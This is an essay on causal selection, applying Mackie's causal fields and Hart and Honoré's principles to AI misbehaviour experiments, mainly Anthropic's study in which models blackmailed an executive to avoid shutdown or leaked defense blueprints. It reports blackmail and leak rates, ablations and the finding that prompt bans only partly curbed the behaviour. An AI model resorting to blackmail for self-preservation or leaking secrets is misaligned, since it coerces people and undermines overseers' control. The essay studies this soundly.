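# Causal Fields and Background Conditions in Explaining AI Misbehavior

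## What does a scenario experiment change, and what does it leave fixed?

A scenario experiment places an AI model in a written or simulated situation and counts how often it misbehaves. Before anyone gives a model real responsibilities, AI companies and outside researchers run such tests to learn whether it would lie, leak secrets or resist a shutdown. When a model misbehaves, researchers usually explain it by naming one or two features of the situation. Philosophers call this causal selection, which means picking one of the many conditions an event needed as "the cause" and treating the rest as mere conditions. The philosopher J. L. Mackie and the legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré wrote influential accounts of how people make that choice, drawing mostly on everyday accidents and court cases.

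In a well-known 2025 experiment, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave Claude Opus 4 control of an email account at a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the AI system down at 5 p.m. that day and that he was having an affair. The model wrote to him and threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Fortune (2025) reported that most leading models turn to unethical means "when their goals or existence are under threat". But the threatening email also depended on the instructions that gave the model its job, a tool for sending mail, an affair to exploit, the use of this model rather than another, and a procedure for drawing text from the model's probabilities. The blackmail could not have happened without some of these, yet we call the threat of shutdown the cause, not the email tool.

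### The parts of a scenario experiment

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text. Software draws one fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete.

The system prompt contains the standing instructions that a model receives before the task begins. It can include a role, a personality, objectives, rules and reference material, according to Anthropic's developer documentation page *System prompts*. OpenAI's programming guide *Libraries* says that the company's models put a developer's instructions ahead of a user's messages. A sentence in the system prompt may therefore have a different effect from the same sentence in an email that the model reads later.

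A model by itself only produces text. Tool access lets that text affect the world. For example, a model has an email tool if the surrounding software treats a certain form of words as the command "send this message". In a simulation, the command need not reach a real mail server, and researchers can count the attempt to send a message as sending it.

The model version is the exact release under test. Companies update their models under the same family name, and OpenAI warns that different snapshots in one family can produce different results, so it advises developers to pin their products to one snapshot. The statement "Claude blackmailed an executive" is therefore incomplete without the model version.

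Sampling settings govern how the software draws from the probabilities. The main one is temperature, which Anthropic's *Glossary* defines as the parameter that controls the randomness of a model's output. In the standard method, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If a model gives two candidate words probabilities of 60% and 40%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to roughly 69% and 31%, and a temperature of 2 changes them to roughly 55% and 45%. A long answer takes hundreds or thousands of draws, and an early one can affect all the later ones. So the same model with the same prompt may blackmail in one run and accept its replacement in the next, which is why researchers report a rate over many runs.

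Researchers use ablations to find out what the rate of misbehavior depends on. An ablation is a rerun of the scenario with one element removed or altered. A scenario element is any part of the situation that someone could add, remove or change, such as the email announcing the shutdown. If the rate falls when an element is removed and everything else stays the same, the behavior depended on that element in that setting. The ablation doesn't show whether the behavior also depended on the parts that stayed the same.

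### The 2025 blackmail study

Anthropic first described the blackmail in May 2025, in the system card for Claude 4, a safety report released with the models. In that version of the scenario, the system prompt included an instruction for the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer in 84% of runs even when the emails described the replacement as a more capable system with the same values.

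A month later Anthropic published a much larger study, *Agentic Misalignment*, which covered 16 models from several developers. Each model played "Alex", an AI agent that oversaw a company's email and could read all the messages and send its own without human approval. In a first demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 used a real desktop through screenshots and a virtual mouse. That was too cumbersome for hundreds of runs, so in the main experiments the researchers put the emails in the prompt as structured text.

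They built two main scenarios. In the blackmail scenario, Alex reads that Kyle, a new executive, is having an affair. In the espionage scenario, Alex works for a military contractor, holds confidential defense blueprints, and gets a request for them from a competitor. Within each scenario the researchers varied two elements:

- **Replacement threat.** Internal emails announce that the company will decommission Alex later that day and install a new model. In the versions without a threat, very clear emails state that the company will not replace Alex.
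- **Goal conflict.** The system prompt gives Alex a goal, in most runs to serve American interests, and the emails show the company turning toward a "global perspective". In the versions without a conflict, Alex has no assigned goal and the emails imply no difference of priorities.

Combining the threat and the conflict gives four arms: both, the threat alone, the conflict alone, and neither. The last is the control, which measures how often a model misbehaves when it has the opportunity but no evident motive. The researchers ran each model 100 times in each arm and scored the transcripts with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and some simple text matching.

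Removing the goal conflict or the threat took more than deleting a sentence. To remove the goal conflict while keeping the threat, the researchers took the goal out of the system prompt and the clash of priorities out of the emails. They also rewrote the description of the successor model so that it had the same goals and better performance, instead of opposite goals. To remove the threat, they added a reassurance. A difference between two arms is therefore the effect of a bundle of changes, for which a label like "the goal conflict" is shorthand. This design is reasonable, since a scenario with half a goal conflict would make little sense.

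The researchers also shaped the rest of the scenario. They tested draft prompts on Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4 and kept revising them to make harmful behavior from those two models more likely. To limit misbehavior to one act that they could count, they removed harmless alternatives. The emails implied that colleagues had already tried and failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the rest of the board were out of reach, and that Kyle's likely successors shared his views. Removing these alternatives was probably important to the result. In the system card, Anthropic had noted that Claude Opus 4 strongly preferred ethical means, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, and that the design left it only blackmail or acceptance.

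The experimenters tuned the prompts on two Claude models, so comparisons between companies need care. High rates in other models are more striking because the prompts were not tuned on them, while a low rate may only mean that nobody looked for a prompt that would have raised it. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) give the same warning about a newer set of scenarios in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. The tuning also affects how to divide blame between model and experimenter, but the first step is to establish what the rates were.

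### The rates

| Model (2025) | Goal conflict and replacement threat | Replacement threat alone | Neither (control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These are blackmail rates for six of the 16 models, all from 2025 or earlier. Anthropic has since reported that its Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onward never blackmail in this evaluation. With 100 runs, the rates are fairly precise. An observed 80% is compatible with a true rate between about 71% and 87%, and an observed 0% with a true rate of up to 3% or 4%.

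The control column is the strongest part of the evidence. No model in the controls resorted to blackmail, even though the affair was still in the emails and the email tool still worked, so leverage and opportunity alone were not enough to cause it.

GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-R1 blackmailed at practically the same rate when both the threat and the goal conflict were present, but at 0%, 51% and 66% respectively without the goal conflict. The threat alone had no effect on GPT-4.1 detectable in 100 runs, while for Claude Opus 4 it was nearly sufficient, given everything else in the scenario. Llama 4 Maverick did not blackmail in any arm, though Anthropic found that a small addition to the prompt raised its rate to 12%. How much the threat contributed therefore varied by model.

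The post's main figures for a goal conflict without a threat come from the espionage scenario. The emails guaranteed that Alex would keep its position and made clear that leaking the blueprints would not increase its influence at the company. Every model leaked at least some of the time, at rates ranging from 4% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 100% for three models. Claude Opus 4 leaked in 57% of runs and GPT-4.1 in 99%. In the control arm, Llama 4 Maverick leaked once in 100 runs and no other model leaked.

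### What varied and what did not

The next table lists the conditions on which the blackmail result depended or may have depended. A "background setting" is a condition that a study holds fixed or does not discuss, though the behavior may depend on it. "Side test" means that the researchers varied the condition outside the main four-arm comparison and on one model only.

| Condition | What it was in the blackmail runs | Varied? |
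|---|---|---|
| Replacement threat | Decommissioning the same day, or a promise of no replacement | Yes, main element |
| Goal conflict | An assigned goal against the company's new direction, or no assigned goal | Yes, main element |
| Model version | 16 models | Yes, as a check on generality |
| Content of the goal | Serve American interests | Side test, in the espionage scenario |
| Ban on the harmful act in the system prompt | Absent | Side test |
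| Request to judge whether the situation is a test | Absent | Side test |
| Role and name | "Alex", an email agent | No |
| Request to deliberate before acting | Present | No |
| Material for blackmail | Emails revealing the affair | No |
| Harmless ways out | Closed off | No |
| Tool access | All company mail, sending without approval | No |
| Training of each model | Whatever its developer had done | No |
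| Sampling settings | No temperature given in the post | No |
| Scoring | Claude Sonnet 3.7 and text matching | No |

A few of the rows marked "No" may be trivial, but the AI's name is less clearly so. The 2025 study called every model Alex. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a related test, about sabotage of cancer research, in which Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

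Scoring belongs on the list too, although it affects how many cases are counted rather than how the model behaves. *Agentic Misalignment* in Inspect Evals, a public library of AI tests, is a version of the study's code with settings for the goal, the threat, extra instructions, the grading model and more. Its maintainers repeated six of the original measurements with ten runs each. For blackmail by Claude Opus 4, they measured 90%, close to the original 96%. For espionage by the same model with only a goal conflict, they found leaks in all ten runs, where Anthropic had measured 57%. If the true rate in their set-up were 57%, ten out of ten would happen by chance about four times in a thousand, so something other than the two main elements probably differed. The default grader is one possible cause, since Inspect Evals uses Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 3.7, but ten runs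 are too few to settle it.

### What the researchers concluded

Anthropic concluded from the control arms that the misbehavior is "causally downstream of goal conflicts or threats to the models' autonomy", but does not claim that these are the only possible causes. The researchers add that the prompts put many important facts side by side, which may have nudged models toward using all of them, including the affair.

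The conclusion is sound as far as the ablations go, since removing both the goal conflict and the threat, with the rest of the scenario unchanged, stops the blackmail. But the same argument applies to other rows of the table. Keeping both elements and replacing Claude Opus 4 with Llama 4 Maverick also lowers the rate from 96% to 0%. Keeping both and deleting the affair would prevent the blackmail too, because there would be nothing to blackmail Kyle with. The data show that the behavior depended on the goal conflict and the threat, but not that it depended on them more than on the model or the affair, and the researchers did not claim that it did. The two elements stand out because the researchers built the main comparison around them.

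Changing the models' training while holding the scenarios fixed points to a different cause. In May 2026 Kutasov and colleagues, also at Anthropic, did this with test scenarios of this kind. They attributed the blackmail largely to gaps in safety training, which at the time of Claude 4 had consisted almost entirely of chat conversations without tools. That same month, according to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, the company said in a post on X that it believed the "original cause" was internet text portraying AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. These explanations don't contradict each other. The 2025 study concerns why a given model blackmails in one version of a scenario and not in another, while the 2026 work concerns why one model blackmails when a differently trained one does not. Each question has its own range of cases, which Mackie called a causal field, and anything constant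 across that range is excluded as an answer to that question.

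## What is a causal field?

The causal field is a concept added to a definition of "cause" to fix a problem with it. In *Causes and Conditions*, Mackie (1965) asked what people claim when they call one event the cause of another, and he used a house fire as his main example.

### The short-circuit and the house fire

Experts investigate a house fire and conclude that an electrical short-circuit caused it, though they know the short-circuit was neither necessary nor sufficient for the fire. It wasn't necessary because a short-circuit somewhere else or an overturned oil stove could also have set the house on fire. It wasn't sufficient because the house would not have caught fire if nothing flammable had been nearby, or if there had been a good sprinkler in the right spot. The experts' conclusion therefore doesn't fit the tempting definition of a cause as an earlier event that is both necessary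 and sufficient for its effect.

According to Mackie, the short-circuit belonged to a set of conditions, along with the inflammable material and the lack of a sprinkler, that were together enough to start a fire. The others would not have been enough without the short-circuit, but different sets of conditions could also have started a fire. A member of such a set is an INUS condition: an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient.

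The idea has an exact form. Let *P* stand for the fire, *A* for the short-circuit, *B* for the inflammable material and *C* for a sprinkler. *A*, *B* and not-*C* are together sufficient for *P*, and none of the three is superfluous, so they form a minimal sufficient condition. The fire has other minimal sufficient conditions, for instance one that includes the oil stove. Now let *X* stand for whatever *A* needs alongside it, here *B* and not-*C*, and let *Y* stand for all the other minimal sufficient conditions, joined by "or". The house catches fire if and only if this holds:

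(*AX* or *Y*)

*A* is an INUS condition of *P* if, for some *X* and *Y*, (*AX* or *Y*) is necessary and sufficient for *P*, but neither *A* nor *X* is sufficient on its own. The phrase "at least an INUS condition" also covers simpler cases, where *X* drops out because *A* is sufficient on its own, *Y* drops out because *P* cannot occur any other way, or both.

On this account, someone who says "*A* caused *P*" usually claims that *A* is at least an INUS condition of *P*, that *A* and its partners *X* were present on the occasion, and that every alternative route in *Y* was absent. If *A* is the replacement threat in a run where Claude Opus 4 blackmails the executive Kyle, *X* includes the emails about the affair, the email tool and the lack of harmless options. *Y* covers other routes to the same act, such as an order from the company to blackmail him. No blackmail occurred in the control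 runs, which supports the claim about *Y* because it shows that the rest of the scenario was not an alternative route.

We can make such a claim without knowing all of *X* and *Y*. Mackie compares this to knowing that someone is at the door without knowing who. He also explains how a controlled experiment can support such a claim. If two cases differ in only one respect, and the effect occurs in only one of them, the differing factor is at least an INUS condition. If the cases differ in several respects, the comparison shows only that a cause is among those differences. For example, people can discover that drinking wine causes intoxication before they know that the alcohol is responsible. Anthropic's goal conflict likewise combines several changes.

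Some conditions fit the formula without being causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) gives the best-known example. Factory hooters sound in Manchester at five o'clock, and workers in London go home. Combined with suitable other conditions, the Manchester hooters count as an INUS condition of the Londoners' leaving, although both events happen only because it is five o'clock. In his later work Mackie therefore required a cause to be causally prior to its effect. A rough test is whether removing the condition would prevent the effect, and silencing the Manchester hooters would not keep anyone in London at work. Ablations provide such a test because researchers add or remove the element themselves, but reading transcripts does not. Some of the models in Anthropic's study wrote that "self-preservation is critical" before they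 blackmailed Kyle, but the threat may have produced both the sentence and the blackmail.

### "In relation to the field F"

Mackie took the notion of a causal field from his teacher John Anderson, a Scottish philosopher at the University of Sydney. Mackie notes that Anderson used it in *The Problem of Causality* (1938) to overcome difficulties in John Stuart Mill's account of causation. In 1955, Mackie applied it to questions of legal and moral responsibility.

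The notion is useful because a question like "What causes influenza?" can mean two things. It can mean why some human beings catch influenza and others do not. The field is then human beings in general, and the virus is part of the answer. It can also mean why only some people fall ill in places where the virus is already present. The virus is present in every case in that field, so only something that varies from person to person, such as immunity, can explain the difference.

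Mackie makes the same point about a single man who develops skin cancer. If we ask why he has it now but did not have it before, the field is his own life, and his exposure to radiation may be the cause. If we ask why he has it when other men with the same exposure do not, the radiation cannot be the cause, because all the men in the field received it, but some unidentified feature of his constitution might be. Both questions are about the same man and the same illness, but they compare his case with different ones.

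A causal field is a range of cases in which an effect sometimes occurs and sometimes does not. A cause is something that distinguishes the cases in which the effect occurs from the rest. A feature shared by every case in the field cannot distinguish them, so it cannot be a cause within that field.

With a field, "*A* caused *P*" is short for "*A* caused *P* in relation to the field *F*", and (*AX* or *Y*) has to be necessary and sufficient only given the features that hold throughout *F*. This also removes an old difficulty, which is that a sufficient condition for the house fire would otherwise have to rule out every possible interference, including a nuclear explosion that destroys the Earth just after the short-circuit. Mackie can reply that such an explosion would take us outside the field. For the same reason, someone who asks what causes influenza in human beings can ignore the fact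 that a suspected cause has no effect on rats.

The experts who ask why this house caught fire on this occasion and not on others take the history of the house as their causal field. They still have to decide which features belong to "the house". If they include the inflammable material, it becomes part of the field, and they cannot also list it as a condition of the fire. Mackie calls this choice "in general an arbitrary matter", but he adds that a feature "cannot be treated in both ways at once". Anyone who says the house burned partly because of a feature implies that it would still have been this house without that feature.

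If the question is why Claude Opus 4 blackmails in some versions of a scenario and not in others, its training is part of the field, so under the rule against double treatment the training cannot also be a cause. A differently trained model would be a different model version, just as a radically different building would be a different house. Researchers who want to name training as a cause need a field that contains models with different training, as Kutasov and colleagues had.

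Even where the choice of field is arbitrary, the effect must occur in part of the field and be absent from the rest. For instance, a field made up only of Llama 4 Maverick's runs in the main arms of Anthropic's study contains no blackmail to explain.

Mackie kept the idea in his book *The Cement of the Universe* (1974). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes its description of the field as "a background against which the causing goes on". It also cites the book's example of a person whose birth causes their death. Birth cannot be the cause of a death in a field where everyone has been born and has lived for a while, but it can in a field that also includes people who were never born. According to the lecture notes *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe*, the book puts only some of the things people dismiss as mere conditions in the field, and treats others as real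 causes that people leave out for practical reasons. Anthropic's email tool could be either. It is background if every run in the field has it, and one of the causes if some runs lack it, even if nobody thinks it worth mentioning.

### The blackmail rates in four fields

The question "Why did the model blackmail Kyle?" is as incomplete as the question about influenza. Using figures from Anthropic's study, we can answer it in at least four ways, one for each of the fields below.

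| Field | What varies within it | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, no goal conflict | Replacement threat | 0% without it, 86% with it |
| GPT-4.1, under a replacement threat | Goal conflict | 0% without it, 80% with it |
| All 16 models, replacement threat alone | The model | From 0% to 86% |
| Claude Opus 4, threat and goal conflict | A direct prohibition in the system prompt | 96% without it, 37% with it |

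When Claude Opus 4 has no goal conflict, whether it resorts to blackmail depends almost entirely on the threat of replacement. This result best fits the popular picture of an AI system that blackmails someone to avoid being shut down.

The cause is different when the field is GPT-4.1 under threat. Every run in that field includes the threat, so the threat cannot be the cause relative to it. The main difference between the runs with blackmail and those without is the goal conflict. It is unclear whether GPT-4.1 also needed the threat, because the study's main results include no blackmail rate for a goal conflict alone. Anthropic writes that both kinds of motivation were "sufficient to trigger" misbehavior, which is true of some models and scenarios and false of others. But GPT-4.1's 0% is not evidence against the finding about Claude Opus 4, because GPT-4.1 is outside that finding's field,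 like the rats in the influenza example.

In the field of all 16 models under threat alone, the scenario is the same in every run, so the differences in the blackmail rate come from the model. Between the extremes, Gemini 2.5 Pro blackmailed in 78% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4 in 25% and GPT-4.5 in 6%. But "the model" is an even larger cluster of factors than "drinking wine". It includes the architecture, the training text, the safety training and everything else the developers did differently. The comparison shows that there is a cause somewhere in that cluster but doesn't identify it.

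The fourth field comes from a side test of whether simple instructions would stop the blackmail. Anthropic added three prohibitions to the system prompt, one of which told Claude Opus 4 not to spread personal affairs or use them as leverage. It reported that the instructions did not reliably stop the behavior, since the model still blackmailed in 37% of runs. But the drop to 37% also shows that most of the blackmail depended on the absence of a prohibition, just as the fire depended on the absence of a sprinkler. This condition is easy to overlook because nothing in the original prompt points to the missing rule. It mattered less for leaking blueprints, where the same three prohibitions lowered the rate only from 96% to 75%.

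Every run lacks countless things, such as a colleague to warn Kyle or a second AI system to check the outgoing mail. Any of these absences might also have been a condition of the blackmail, but the missing prohibition is the one whose effect the researchers measured.

### From single events to rates

Mackie's formula covers effects that either happen or don't, and sets of conditions that guarantee them. None of the scenario elements guarantees blackmail. Even with both the threat and the goal conflict, Claude Opus 4 refrained from blackmail in four of 100 runs, because sampling involves chance. The account can be adapted to allow for chance in two ways, each suited to a different question.

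A causal claim can treat the rate of a behavior as the effect. Mackie allows for effects that vary in size, and defines their total cause as the complete set of factors on which the size depends. A factor is a partial cause if the size of the effect varies with it while all the other factors stay constant. An effect that is either present or absent is the limiting case. A claim in this form would be that the replacement threat raised Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 0% to 86% in the field of runs without a goal conflict.

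The size of an effect depends on the causal field, just as what counts as the cause does. Adding a goal conflict to a replacement threat raises the blackmail rate by 80 percentage points for GPT-4.1 but by only 10 for Claude Opus 4, whose rate was already near the maximum. No single figure therefore measures how much the goal conflict matters.

The other way is to keep the single run as the effect and count the random draws among its conditions. The same model with the same prompt and the same draws should produce the same text, apart from small numerical variations in the computation. In principle, then, each run has an answer to whether the model would still have blackmailed Kyle without a given element. Nobody can observe that answer directly, but the rates limit what it can be.

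Suppose Claude Opus 4 blackmails in 96 of 100 runs with both elements. Now imagine the same 100 runs, with the same random draws, but without the goal conflict. At the measured rate, the model would blackmail in 86 and hold back in 14. The goal conflict was therefore a but-for condition, meaning that the blackmail would not have occurred without it, in at least 10 and at most 14 of the original 96 blackmail runs, or only about 10% to 15%. The same calculation for the missing prohibition gives 59 to 63 of the 96 runs, or 61% to 66%. These ranges assume that the measured rates are exact, but with 100 runs a rate can easily be off by several percentage points.

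By this measure, the lack of a prohibition mattered in far more of the blackmail runs than the goal conflict did, although Anthropic varied the prohibition only in a side test. The figures also fit the role Mackie later gave probability. According to the *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe*, he took a probability to measure how likely an event of one kind is to be necessary, in the circumstances, for an event of another kind. He rejected the view that causing something simply means making it more probable.

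In most of the 96 runs, then, the threat would have been enough without the goal conflict. If the goal conflict would also have been enough without the threat in some of them, those runs resemble another of Mackie's examples, in which lightning strikes a barn full of straw just as a tramp throws a burning cigarette into it. Either one alone would have started the fire, so neither was necessary. Mackie says that people hesitate to call either one the cause, and under his analysis they don't have to. In his later book he says that the two together caused the fire, and that is also the safer way to describe such runs.

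### Does the choice of field make causes subjective?

If the threat is the cause in one field and the model is the cause in another, researchers can seem free to choose the cause by choosing the field. A developer could blame the scenario by holding the model fixed and varying the scenario, while a critic could blame the model by doing the reverse.

But once someone has chosen the field, the facts determine the answer. In the runs of GPT-4.1 without a goal conflict, the blackmail rate was 0% both with and without the replacement threat, so as far as 100 runs in each arm can show, the threat caused no blackmail. In the corresponding runs of Claude Opus 4, it did. No choice of field gives the threat an effect in the first set of runs or removes its effect in the second. Causal claims are relative in the way that directions are. Whether a town lies to the north or south depends on which city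 we measure from, but once we have chosen the city, the answer is a matter of fact.

Anderson is unlikely to have proposed a subjective theory of causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Anderson* (2012) describes him as a realist who held that our interests may direct our attention to something, but that the truth about it does not depend on them. Kaiserman's *Cause and Context* (2016) defends a more recent, related idea, contextualism about causal language, which holds that the context in which someone utters a causal sentence helps to fix what the sentence means. Whether the sentence is then true still depends on the facts.

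The objection does identify a practical problem, since Mackie concedes that speakers often take the field for granted or indicate it only roughly. Two people can appear to disagree about why a model blackmailed someone when each is right about a different field. A true claim can also mislead readers who assume the wrong field. "The threat of replacement caused the blackmail" is true of Claude Opus 4 in Anthropic's scenario, but a reader who takes it as a claim about AI models in general will wrongly expect the same from GPT-4.1.

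Fixing the field does not always leave a single cause. If the field is a set of Claude Opus 4 runs in which the threat, the affair and the email tool are each present in some runs and absent in others, all three are INUS conditions of the blackmail. Mackie accepts this, writing that each necessary member of the set "can equally be regarded as the cause" and that it is "quite arbitrary" to call some of them main causes and others secondary. Yet almost everyone would name the threat before the email tool. Hart and Honoré argued that such preferences are principled because people look for the condition that departs from what is normal.

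## Why is one condition called the cause and the others mere conditions?

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill thought that no principle lay behind the choice of one condition as the cause. In *A System of Logic* (1843), he argued that the real cause of an event is the whole set of conditions that together produced it. He wrote that, philosophically speaking, we have "no right to give the name of cause to one of them" (quoted in Summers 2018, *Commonsense Causation in the Law*).

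If a man slips while climbing a ladder and dies in the fall, people say he died because his foot slipped. They don't mention his weight, which was also necessary, because everyone takes it for granted. When a casting vote passes a bill, people may say the person who cast it caused everything that followed, though that vote contributed no more than any other. Mill concluded that people pick the condition that is most conspicuous or suits their purpose, and that almost any condition can be "the cause" on some occasion.

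Mill's alternative is accurate but hard to use. The full cause of a single blackmail email would include thousands of conditions and an endless list of absences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* points out that if every necessary condition is a cause, then one cause of the Spanish Armada's defeat was that no Martian spaceships came to help it.

### Hart and Honoré's two principles

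Hart and Honoré took the opposite view in a book also called *Causation in the Law* (1959, revised 1985). They agreed that every event needs many conditions, but they thought that people follow principles when they pick out one as the cause, that a philosopher can find and state these principles, and that judges rely on them when they appeal to common sense. Dray (1986) writes in *Causal Judgment in Attributive and Explanatory Contexts* that philosophers scarcely noticed the distinction between causes and conditions before Mill, and took little interest in it until R. G. Collingwood discussed it in the 1930s.

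Hart and Honoré thought a cause is essentially something that interferes with the normal course of events. They thought people apply this idea through two principles, one about abnormal conditions and one about human choices.

Under the abnormality principle, people prefer to name abnormal conditions as causes. A condition is normal if it is "present as part of the usual state or mode of operation" of whatever they are asking about. A house fire needs oxygen, but houses always contain it, so people name the short-circuit as the cause. If a fire breaks out in a laboratory where staff take special precautions to keep oxygen out, they may well name the oxygen. Dray gives the example of hurricane damage, which people attribute to the hurricane where hurricanes don't normally happen, but to residents who failed to protect their houses where hurricanes are common.

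What counts as normal can depend on norms as well as frequency. Hart and Honoré write that what is normal is often "an artefact of human habit, custom, or convention". *Causation in the Law*, an undated draft entry by John Gardner, gives an example of each standard. A highway bridge collapse is abnormal because it hardly ever happens, and a theft by a police officer investigating a burglary is abnormal because it violates a norm.

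Custom also explains how an omission can be a cause. Mill discussed an army that the enemy surprised because a sentinel had left his post. He denied that the sentinel's absence produced anything, since it only failed to prevent the surprise. Hart and Honoré instead count an omission as a cause when something that normally prevents the harm fails to do so. For example, someone catches a cold because he didn't wrap up, or a driver crashes because she drove in the dark without lights. The sentinel's absence is a cause by this standard because armies normally post sentinels. The absence of Martian spaceships isn't, because nobody normally gets help from them.

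By this standard, the missing ban on blackmail in Anthropic's scenario is a mere condition as long as companies do not normally write such bans into their system prompts. If such bans became routine, people might call the lack of one the cause of the blackmail, even though its effect on the model would be the same.

The choice principle gives special status to a free, deliberate and informed human act. Suppose a man knows a hurricane is coming and secretly weakens the bracing of his neighbor's roof. When the roof collapses, people call the sabotage the cause, not the hurricane. Such an act can be the cause even if it was natural and probable, so the choice principle is more than a special case of the abnormality principle. People also tend to stop at such an act when they trace causes back. Just before the collapse, the weak bracing and the wind were together enough to bring the roof down,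 but people look past the bracing to the man who weakened it, and rarely go on to whatever led him to do it.

An act counts as fully voluntary only if the person did not act under a threat, out of duty or for lack of any real alternative. Dray points out that applying this test requires value judgments. We accept that a drawn gun forced someone to act, but not that the prospect of a frown did, because we weigh the interests at stake.

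Reports on scenario experiments usually try to explain why the model acted as it did. The model's act is then the effect, and the candidates for its cause are conditions such as the threat and the goal conflict. If the question were who harmed the executive, the choice principle would matter more, and the answer would depend on whether a model's act can be voluntary.

### Drought or government policy?

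Two people can agree about all the conditions of an event and still name different causes. In one of Hart and Honoré's examples, a famine strikes India after a drought. A peasant calls the drought the cause. The World Food Authority blames the Indian government for not building up reserves and treats the drought as a mere condition. In another, a man with a stomach ulcer gets indigestion after eating parsnips. His wife blames the parsnips and his doctor blames the ulcer.

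Hart and Honoré attribute these differences to what each party regards as normal. The peasant is used to a government that stores no food, while the Authority compares India with countries that do. The wife is used to the ulcer, while the doctor compares her husband with people who can eat parsnips without trouble.

Dray adds that people also choose a standard of comparison by their values. The Authority judges the government by what governments with similar powers do, or even by what they ought to do. The peasant expects little from his government, so its failure seems normal to him. The Authority calls the drought normal because droughts happen often enough that a government ought to prepare for them.

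Historians disagree in the same way. A. J. P. Taylor argued that Hitler's prewar policies were normal for a country that was potentially the strongest in Europe. He blamed the other powers for the Second World War because they had neither kept Germany weak nor helped it regain its natural weight. Hugh Trevor-Roper objected that Hitler was far more aggressive than his predecessors. According to Dray, Taylor measured Hitler against several centuries of great-power politics, while Trevor-Roper used a shorter period with higher standards of conduct. More facts about the 1930s would not have settled the matter unless they had also agreed on a standard.

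The same problem can arise with AI models. A researcher who thinks it normal for models of a certain generation to resort to blackmail when threatened will look for the cause in the scenario, while one who compares the model with a conscientious employee will look for it in the model.

### Explaining a harm and attributing it

Hart and Honoré distinguish two reasons people look for causes. In an explanatory inquiry, people do not yet understand why something happened. In an attributive inquiry, they know what happened and want to know whether they can attribute it to a particular person or event.

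Dray uses a plane crash as an example. Investigators may find a mechanical fault and trace it to a mechanic who negligently failed to repair it, which explains the crash. But if they also know that the pilot could have corrected the fault in flight and did not, they have to decide whether to attribute the crash to the pilot or the mechanic.

Lawyers are mostly concerned with attribution, but Hart and Honoré held that the same principles govern attribution and explanation. Dray went further and concluded that there is no separate attributive kind of causal judgment. If the pilot's failure displaces the mechanic's as the cause, an explanation that stopped at the mechanic was mistaken. On this view, people who want to assign responsibility and people who want to understand differ only in how they intend to use the answer.

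Calling someone the cause of a harm is also different from holding that person responsible for it. Hart and Honoré discuss an old New York rule under which a person who negligently started a fire had to pay only for the first neighboring house that burned, even if the fire spread along the row. They argue that a legal policy can limit what he must pay for but not what he caused. Conversely, the law may require an employer to pay for harm that only an employee caused.

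Some critics accept the principles for explaining harm but not for attributing responsibility for it. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* reports the objection that the principles can make a person pay for massive losses after one careless moment. The condition that best explains a harm may not be the fairest basis for deciding who should pay for it.

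### When a later event displaces an earlier cause

An abnormal condition or voluntary act may stop counting as the cause because of something that happens afterward. Hart and Honoré worked out detailed rules for this, which Lipton (1992) summarizes in *Causation Outside the Law*. The table gives the main cases, most of them theirs.

| First act | What else happened | Did the first act cause the final harm? |
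|---|---|---|
| A throws a lit cigarette into bracken | The fire is about to go out when B deliberately pours petrol on it, and the forest burns down | No, B's act did |
| A knocks B to the ground | At that moment a tree falls on B and kills him | No, A caused only the bruises |
| A negligent driver runs someone over | A falling tree had already injured the victim, who would otherwise have survived | Yes |
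| An owner leaves a car unlocked overnight in New York City | A thief takes it | Yes |
| Someone leaves a small fire burning | An unexpected hurricane spreads it | No |
| Someone leaves a small fire burning, knowing that a hurricane is on its way | The hurricane spreads it | Yes |

Under one rule, a later voluntary act displaces an earlier one as the cause if the second person meant to exploit the situation the first had created, so B's petrol displaces A's cigarette. The rule has an exception for opportunities that people are known to exploit, so the theft does not displace the car owner's carelessness.

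Under the other main rule, a later event displaces an act as the cause if it is abnormal and independent of the act, or if the two coincide by an unlikely chance, provided that the person who acted did not foresee it. A falling tree, for example, can displace the act only if it falls afterward, because a tree that has already fallen is one of the circumstances in which the person acts. For the same reason, if a man dies from a blow because his skull was unusually thin, courts hold that the person who struck him caused his death, however rare the condition.

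Gardner questions why a later abnormality should displace an earlier one. Suppose A stabs a man who would have survived the wound, but a bridge collapses under his ambulance and he drowns. The collapse has to be part of the explanation, but it is not obvious why adding it should remove the stabbing. The effect of the collapse also depended partly on the stabbing, since the man was on the bridge only because A had stabbed him. Gardner suggests that judges set such limits on causation partly by deciding which risks a wrongdoer should bear.

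The rules also cover only sudden breaks, whereas causes seem to fade gradually too. Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon may be a necessary condition for someone reading an encyclopedia today, but few people would call it a cause, even if they could find no single later event that displaced it.

### Lipton's objections and his repair

Lipton accepts that people distinguish causes from mere conditions, and that abnormal events and voluntary acts often count as causes. But he argues that Hart and Honoré's account fails in several kinds of cases.

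Many causes are normal. For example, the sun warms a rock, an elderly man dies of pneumonia, and Jones changes jobs to earn more money. People seldom mention that sunlight warms rocks, but only because everyone knows it. They would not deny that the sunlight was the cause.

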